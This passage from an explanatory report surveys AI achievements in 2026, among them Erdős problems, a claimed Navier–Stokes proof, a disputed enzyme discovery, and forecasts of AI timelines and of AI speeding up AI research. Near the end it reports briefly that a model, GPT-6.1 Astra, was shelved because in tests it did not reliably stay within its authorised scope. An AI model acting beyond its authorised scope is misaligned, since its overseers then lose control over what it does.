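Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about how small the largest number in a set can be if every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. With n numbers, the powers of two make the largest number 2^(n−1), which is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not fall below some fixed positive value. In 1998 Tom Bohman lowered it to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can get as close to zero as one likes when n is large enough.

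Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. It states that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree on k points, provided n is at least k. Astra's proof takes all n! orderings of the points, counts the links at the first point in each, and adds up the counts. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, the total is at most (k − 2)n! if some tree on k points is missing, which means m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than that must therefore contain every tree on k points. Bloom finds the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

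The requirement to use Lean may hide some of a model's ability. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It was that long mainly because it had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could solve a problem and then run out of money while translating the proof into Lean.

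Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month. The total includes work done without the test's fixed budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of two.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth flows always stay smooth, which is one of its Millennium Prize Problems. If they don't, a flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a singularity.

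In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. This settles the prize question as the Clay Institute posed it, because the official wording allows a smooth outside force in a counterexample, but it leaves open whether a flow without such a force can break down.

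About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found the proof 88 hours after the project began. They generated about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's September price. Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people must check that the statement means what mathematicians intended and that the Lean proof matches the written one. In a study published on 6 October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the one in its 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but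 the Lean check supports the paper's written proof less than it first seemed to.

The model's share of the credit is harder to settle. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already devised the main strategy. They built a solution from an infinite series of layers, each well behaved alone, which together produce a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force wasn't smooth. The model found a way past that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

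OpenAI's staff steered the work too. They began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used OpenAI's Codex software to pass useful ideas between groups of agents.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using several AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two teams' results on fluids without viscosity differ in that only Buckmaster and Alpöge's includes an outside force.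 This difference is some evidence against copying, but it doesn't exclude a smaller influence.

Mathematicians have so far learned little from the proof except that the theorem is true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

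### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If all 372 count as successes, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent.

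About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected some manuscripts whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The 719 manuscripts still online in late October therefore cannot all be counted as established results.

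Checking the rest will be slow because many are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Others were impressed, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who thinks the release matters more than the Navier–Stokes proof.

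People can add a great deal after a model finds a proof. Constantin Kogler, a researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting Astra's proof of a conjecture. OpenAI then published its own proof, and Kogler posted his version four hours later. He considers it much better, according to Bañuelos (2026) in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*.

OpenAI announced its latest claims on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the speed of algorithms, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It released the model's work on the first two, but outsiders can't check the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. A committee of five physicists has it and wants to be convinced that it is correct before publishing it.

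### A disputed enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent found short repeated stretches of DNA beside two genes, a pattern resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing.

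Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. Human scientists carried out the experiments, which suggest that the system may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody yet knows what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats intriguing and worth investigating. The results appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

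A University of Copenhagen researcher disputes that Claude's finding was new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that the finding matches his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

If the group had identified the same system, people already knew about it, even if they hadn't published. Claude would still have found it independently if Anthropic hadn't trained the model on the group's conversations and the agents had no other access to them. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't be a discovery of something people didn't know.

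### Research that no program can check

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the papers' authors graded the results.

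The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. Using unpublished papers reduces the risk that a model has seen the answer. The authors know the subject well but may favour an approach like their own. Two papers are a very small sample, and the test came before Astra's release. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that success in mathematics carries over to research where someone has to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means.

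### How new are the discoveries?

A result can be new in several ways. It may combine known methods in a way nobody had tried. It may come from a search through many candidates, with a verifier to pick out the good ones. Or it may introduce a new concept or a question that changes what other researchers work on. A result can be new in more than one of these ways, but which is most important varies from result to result.

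| Case | Strongest check | Main kind of novelty | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Direct calculation | Search guided by a verifier | The problem and the evaluator |
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | Lean | New arguments, mostly with known tools | The questions |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean, though the paper differs | Extension of a known method | The strategy, the question and some steering |
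| OpenAI's manuscripts | Lean for about 42 per cent | Mixed, possibly including new questions | Many of the questions |
| Enzyme system | Early experiments | Search through existing data, novelty disputed | Instructions and laboratory work |
| Kirgis's two papers | The original authors' judgement | None that they accepted | The questions |

A sceptic can accept every verified theorem and still argue that the models only recombine human ideas. On this view, people choose the questions, OpenAI spends millions of dollars on thousands of attempts, and Lean identifies the successful ones. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the important idea for Navier–Stokes, and earlier mathematicians supplied the tools for the Erdős problems.

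But Lean can't turn random guesses into a proof. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so those successes weren't luck. Its proofs of problem 126 included three distinct arguments. Recombination is also common in human mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Models whose reasoning stopped at this level could still produce a great deal of new knowledge.

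The evidence is much weaker for new concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A long proof does require a model to find some intermediate statements itself. But after Astra solved problem 1 by finding a counterexample, it was Bloom who looked for the idea that would make it useful elsewhere. He recast the solution's matrices as lattices, regular grids of points, because he found that view more natural.

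People still make an important contribution by choosing what to ask. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that asking the right question is often the main barrier. After OpenAI announced its August results, other models that were already on sale solved at least one of the same problems. This suggests that they could have solved it before anyone thought to ask, although knowing that a solution exists makes a problem easier to pursue.

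The October manuscripts may contain the first evidence of models choosing questions as well. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model did. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

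## How accurate were the forecasts, and what do forecasters expect now?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came decades earlier than most AI researchers expected. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of that standing was about 2054. Forecasts about films, jobs and the wider economy have been more accurate, and some forecasts were too optimistic.

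### Patel's dialogue three years on

Skeptic and Believer, the two characters in *Will scaling work?*, made several claims in December 2023 that are specific enough to grade.

| Claim | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic: good text will run out in 2024 | Refuted | Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens that year, and Epoch AI's median date for using up the stock is 2028 |
| Skeptic: nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds abilities | Undecided | In small models it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, with a few apparent additions |
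| Skeptic: benchmark scores are reaching a plateau | Refuted | Scores rose faster after April 2024 than before |
| Skeptic: models can't correct their own reasoning | Refuted | DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches |
| Believer: self-play will work | Borne out where a program can check the answer | Training on a model's own successful attempts produced the reasoning models |
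| Believer: another eight orders of magnitude of compute will keep improving the models | Undecided | Training compute has grown perhaps 60-fold since GPT-4 |

The plateau claim fails even on SWE-bench and ARC, the tests that Skeptic respected and on which models performed poorly in 2023. Models have since scored 80.9 per cent on the vetted version of SWE-bench and 98 per cent on the first ARC test. Skeptic's evidence, that Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using an estimated five times the compute, was also thin. Under Kaplan's scaling law, five times the compute lowers the loss by only about 8 per cent, so a small difference between the two companies' methods could have hidden the gain.

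Patel thought the question depended heavily on self-play and synthetic data, and that language models would be in deep trouble if neither worked. The method that succeeded worked in the way Believer had described, though it isn't self-play in AlphaGo's sense because the model has no opponent. It is too early to judge Patel's forecast of a 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2040.

### Bets on 2026 and 2027

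In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the blog Nintil offered bets of up to $5,000 at even odds on four things that AI would not do by 2026. The author put the chance of losing at under 5 per cent.

- **A feature film of Hollywood quality from a prompt.** The author seems to have been right. In August 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra looked for a four-minute film with two characters and a coherent plot, made from a one-paragraph prompt, and found no clear example.
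- **A complex program of more than 10,000 lines from a written specification.** The author cancelled this bet in March 2025, having decided that a tool such as Claude Code could do it then or soon.
- **The design of a car, a chip or even a torch, mostly without human work.** This is undecided, because outsiders rarely know how companies divide design work between people and software.
- **At least 30 per cent of the posts and news stories worth sharing.** Nobody has a good count, though Cotra still describes AI agents' writing as poor.

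Evidence against the economist Bryan Caplan's forecast came much sooner. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam about two months later.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a harder bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage donates $20,000. Brundage would need a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. The judges may allow about $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of preparation for each task, but using a separate system for each task won't count.

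Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can afford only two failures, so he needs at least one of these three. If he gets exactly one, AI must also do all of the other seven:

- follow a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
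- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Of the tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, models have come closest to succeeding on games and proofs. Astra matched people on ARC-AGI-3, and it translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, although the Lean version did not match the written proof. To pass the proof task, a model must succeed on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas. The tasks involving code, obituaries and briefs require reliability that models still lack, so Marcus has the easier side of the bet. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 per cent chance of winning.

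### Who was too slow and who was too fast?

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is on a panel that makes regular forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. He compares the panel's forecasts and his own with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
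| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

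Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress, as did the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. But the forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Near the bottom of a benchmark's curve, equal gains in capability multiply the score by the same factor, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

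Company leaders erred the other way. Todd found that what they expected within six months took between six and 18. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Another forecaster said an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium problem that year. It marks that claim as false, though OpenAI announced a proof of one less than nine months after the deadline. At Davos, Amodei talked about models replacing the work of all software developers within a year, which would be by January 2027. He will almost certainly be wrong, because in October OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of research tasks lasting four to eight hours.

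Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how uneven progress has been. In each of five areas, she named one task she gave AI an 80 per cent chance of doing by December and a harder one she gave a 20 per cent chance. If her probabilities were right, AI should do about five of the ten. In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she counts the results as of mid-August. Claude had finished a Pokémon game, several systems had perfect scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI could probably make a simple visual novel. She also considered her harder mathematics forecast beaten in spirit because agents had proved new theorems, though perhaps they couldn't write the papers.

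That makes about four of the ten, with more than four months left. But she knew of no AI that had organised a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and was sure that none had organised a wedding for 100. She thinks agents' poor reliability and judgement would matter a lot in a real project of that size. Her tasks also favour AI somewhat, because she chose ones that were easy to specify.

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project later judged that events in 2025 had moved about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and Todd cites a newer estimate of 70 to 90 per cent. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But models in the scenario can by now complete software tasks that take people months, and Naam calculates that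 this overstates what current models can do on real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Forecasts about the market can fail even when the technical forecast succeeds. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern correctly predicted in 2022 that scaling would keep working, and suggested that mathematics might be the next surprise. Gwern also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT's success later that year pushed them to do it, and Gwern now calls that expectation the essay's most important wrong prediction. Anyone who shared it would have failed to foresee the competition that made models cheap.

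### Extending a trend

Forecasters who extended the recent trend have mostly done better since 2024 than those who expected it to bend. The calculation is simple. If a quantity doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from h to H is

months = d × log₂(H/h)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 12 hours. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. Reaching it would take 15 months (until May 2027) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 27 months (until spring 2028) if it doubles every seven.

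The first seven months are a rough test. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 40 hours by September 2026, compared with 24 hours if it doubles every seven months. METR's November measurements reportedly put GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at about a working week, so the faster rate has held so far. But METR had changed its tasks by then, and it estimated how long the longest ones take humans.

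The starting point matters as much as the rate. The table repeats the calculation from other measurements.

| Starting point | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at 50% success, best estimate: 12 hours | 15 | 27 |
| The same, top of the confidence interval: 66 hours | 5 | 9 |
| The same, bottom of the interval: 5 hours | 20 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success: 4 hours | 22 | 38 |
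| OpenAI's own research tasks at 80% success: 16 minutes | 37 | 65 |

The last row is generous, because the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own tasks has grown much more slowly than METR's trend.

Forecasters also have to decide which period of past progress to extrapolate from. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past results and tests how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. That result supports using the recent, faster rate, but doesn't show how long it will last.

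Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue. Carlini illustrates the danger with NASA, whose share of American federal spending rose from 0.1 per cent in 1958 to about 4 per cent in 1965. Extending that growth would have put NASA's share at 100 per cent by about 1971. But the share halved within five years and never recovered. Carlini sees a similar weakness in extending AI trends, because much of the progress came from spending on the largest training runs, which rose about 1,000-fold between 2019 and 2024.

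### Arguing from a mechanism

The alternative is to identify something that must stop the trend, which means assuming that developers can't find a way around it. Human text is finite, but developers found other training signals. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can do more computation by writing more tokens. In March 2025 Carlini pointed to GPT-4.5, which was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks, as a possible sign of a plateau. More pretraining may well have been giving poor returns, but reinforcement learning kept scores rising.

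Nintil's argument about films has the same form as LeCun's argument about errors. A two-hour film has about 172,000 frames, so for a 90 per cent chance that every frame is right, each must be right with a probability above 0.999999. The author admitted that this treats the frames as independent, which they aren't. The film prediction has held up, but that doesn't show that the calculation was sound. It may have held up more because it is difficult to keep a long story coherent.

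Forecasts based on a mechanism can also be too early. The forecast that AI will soon improve itself very quickly relies on better models speeding up research, and it will be wrong if something else holds the research back.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. The newest forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project in November. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the date Anthropic has given. The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions from the public, and its figures below are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

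| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Anthropic | AI above the most capable people at a wide range of tasks, working for days or weeks alone, in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Early 2027 |
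| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than nine-tenths of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Differences in definition alone can change a forecast by decades. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation, although the two descriptions sound almost alike. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has moved later even as models improved. That question requires a single system to succeed at a school exam, a language test, an old video game and a particular kind of Turing test from a contest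 that no longer exists, so the date is a poor guide to when models will be able to do office work.

The expert panel's median of 2050 is conditional on such AI existing before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the median implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 rather than 50 per cent.

But some of the disagreement is real. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would also satisfy the panel's definition, so AI Futures gives close to even odds that what the panel expects around the middle of the century will arrive before 2028. The panel answered before Astra and METR's study of Anthropic. Its members also underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect its date to move earlier. They were right that the effect on the economy would be slow, though, and their definition covers whole occupations rather than benchmarks.

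Other well-known sceptics have given no comparable probability. LeCun still says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, but that view implies no date for systems of another design. Marcus denied in September that Astra was AGI. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. All three could be right even if cheap models take over much routine work.

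### Will AI speed up AI research?

In November, AI Futures brought forward its forecast for the change from human to AI researchers, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In August, its most optimistic forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the change a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of AI Futures' model put the chance of that outcome below 4 per cent.

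Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when AI systems would surpass human researchers. Extrapolating from staff members' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027. These methods aren't fully independent, since most rely on information from Anthropic.

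Self-reports are a shaky basis for extrapolating uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast by extending the growth of uplift minus one. A May survey by METR (2026) shows how sensitive this method can be. Participants thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, so the excess over one grew from 0.3 to 1. If it grew by the same factor for another year, it would reach 3.3, for a total multiplier of 4.3, but the participants themselves expected only 2.5.

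Whether faster research leads to runaway progress depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the following ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many generations would be finished within 24 months. If each generation needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress never accelerates. METR's finding suggests that Anthropic is somewhere between these cases, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether it will stay there.

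CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and that it found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. But METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

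Others give AI less credit. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, which it said was to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

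In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI Futures' milestone in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but worries that some people have gone too far, treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than as a serious possibility.

### Chips, power and pauses

Even very capable AI researchers need computers for their experiments. Todd observed in an earlier article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the price of compute might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving faster than companies could add chips. Expensive compute shows that demand is strong, but it also limits how many experiments a company can run.

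Electricity could become a tighter limit. Suppose the largest training run uses one gigawatt, compute grows fourfold a year, and chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of electricity each year. After two years, the largest run would need about 8 gigawatts, the output of roughly eight large nuclear reactors. Better algorithms could reduce the power needed, and companies can spread a run over several sites, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build. A war over Taiwan would be worse. Gwern argued in 2022 that even a brief interruption can ruin months of production in a chip factory, and that an invasion could set chips back by several years.

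Companies also slowed themselves down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If time horizons double every four months, halting all progress for two weeks would make the horizon about 8 per cent shorter, too small a difference to see on METR's chart. A one-year halt would leave it at an eighth of its expected length.

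A longer slowdown would need agreement. Amodei called for one in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's proposal to track progress by its base models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Perplexity would show improvements in pretraining but miss most of what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

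Pauses also make forecasts harder to grade. AI Futures' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments do slow it that much, and 2027 passes without AI that can replace human researchers, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.
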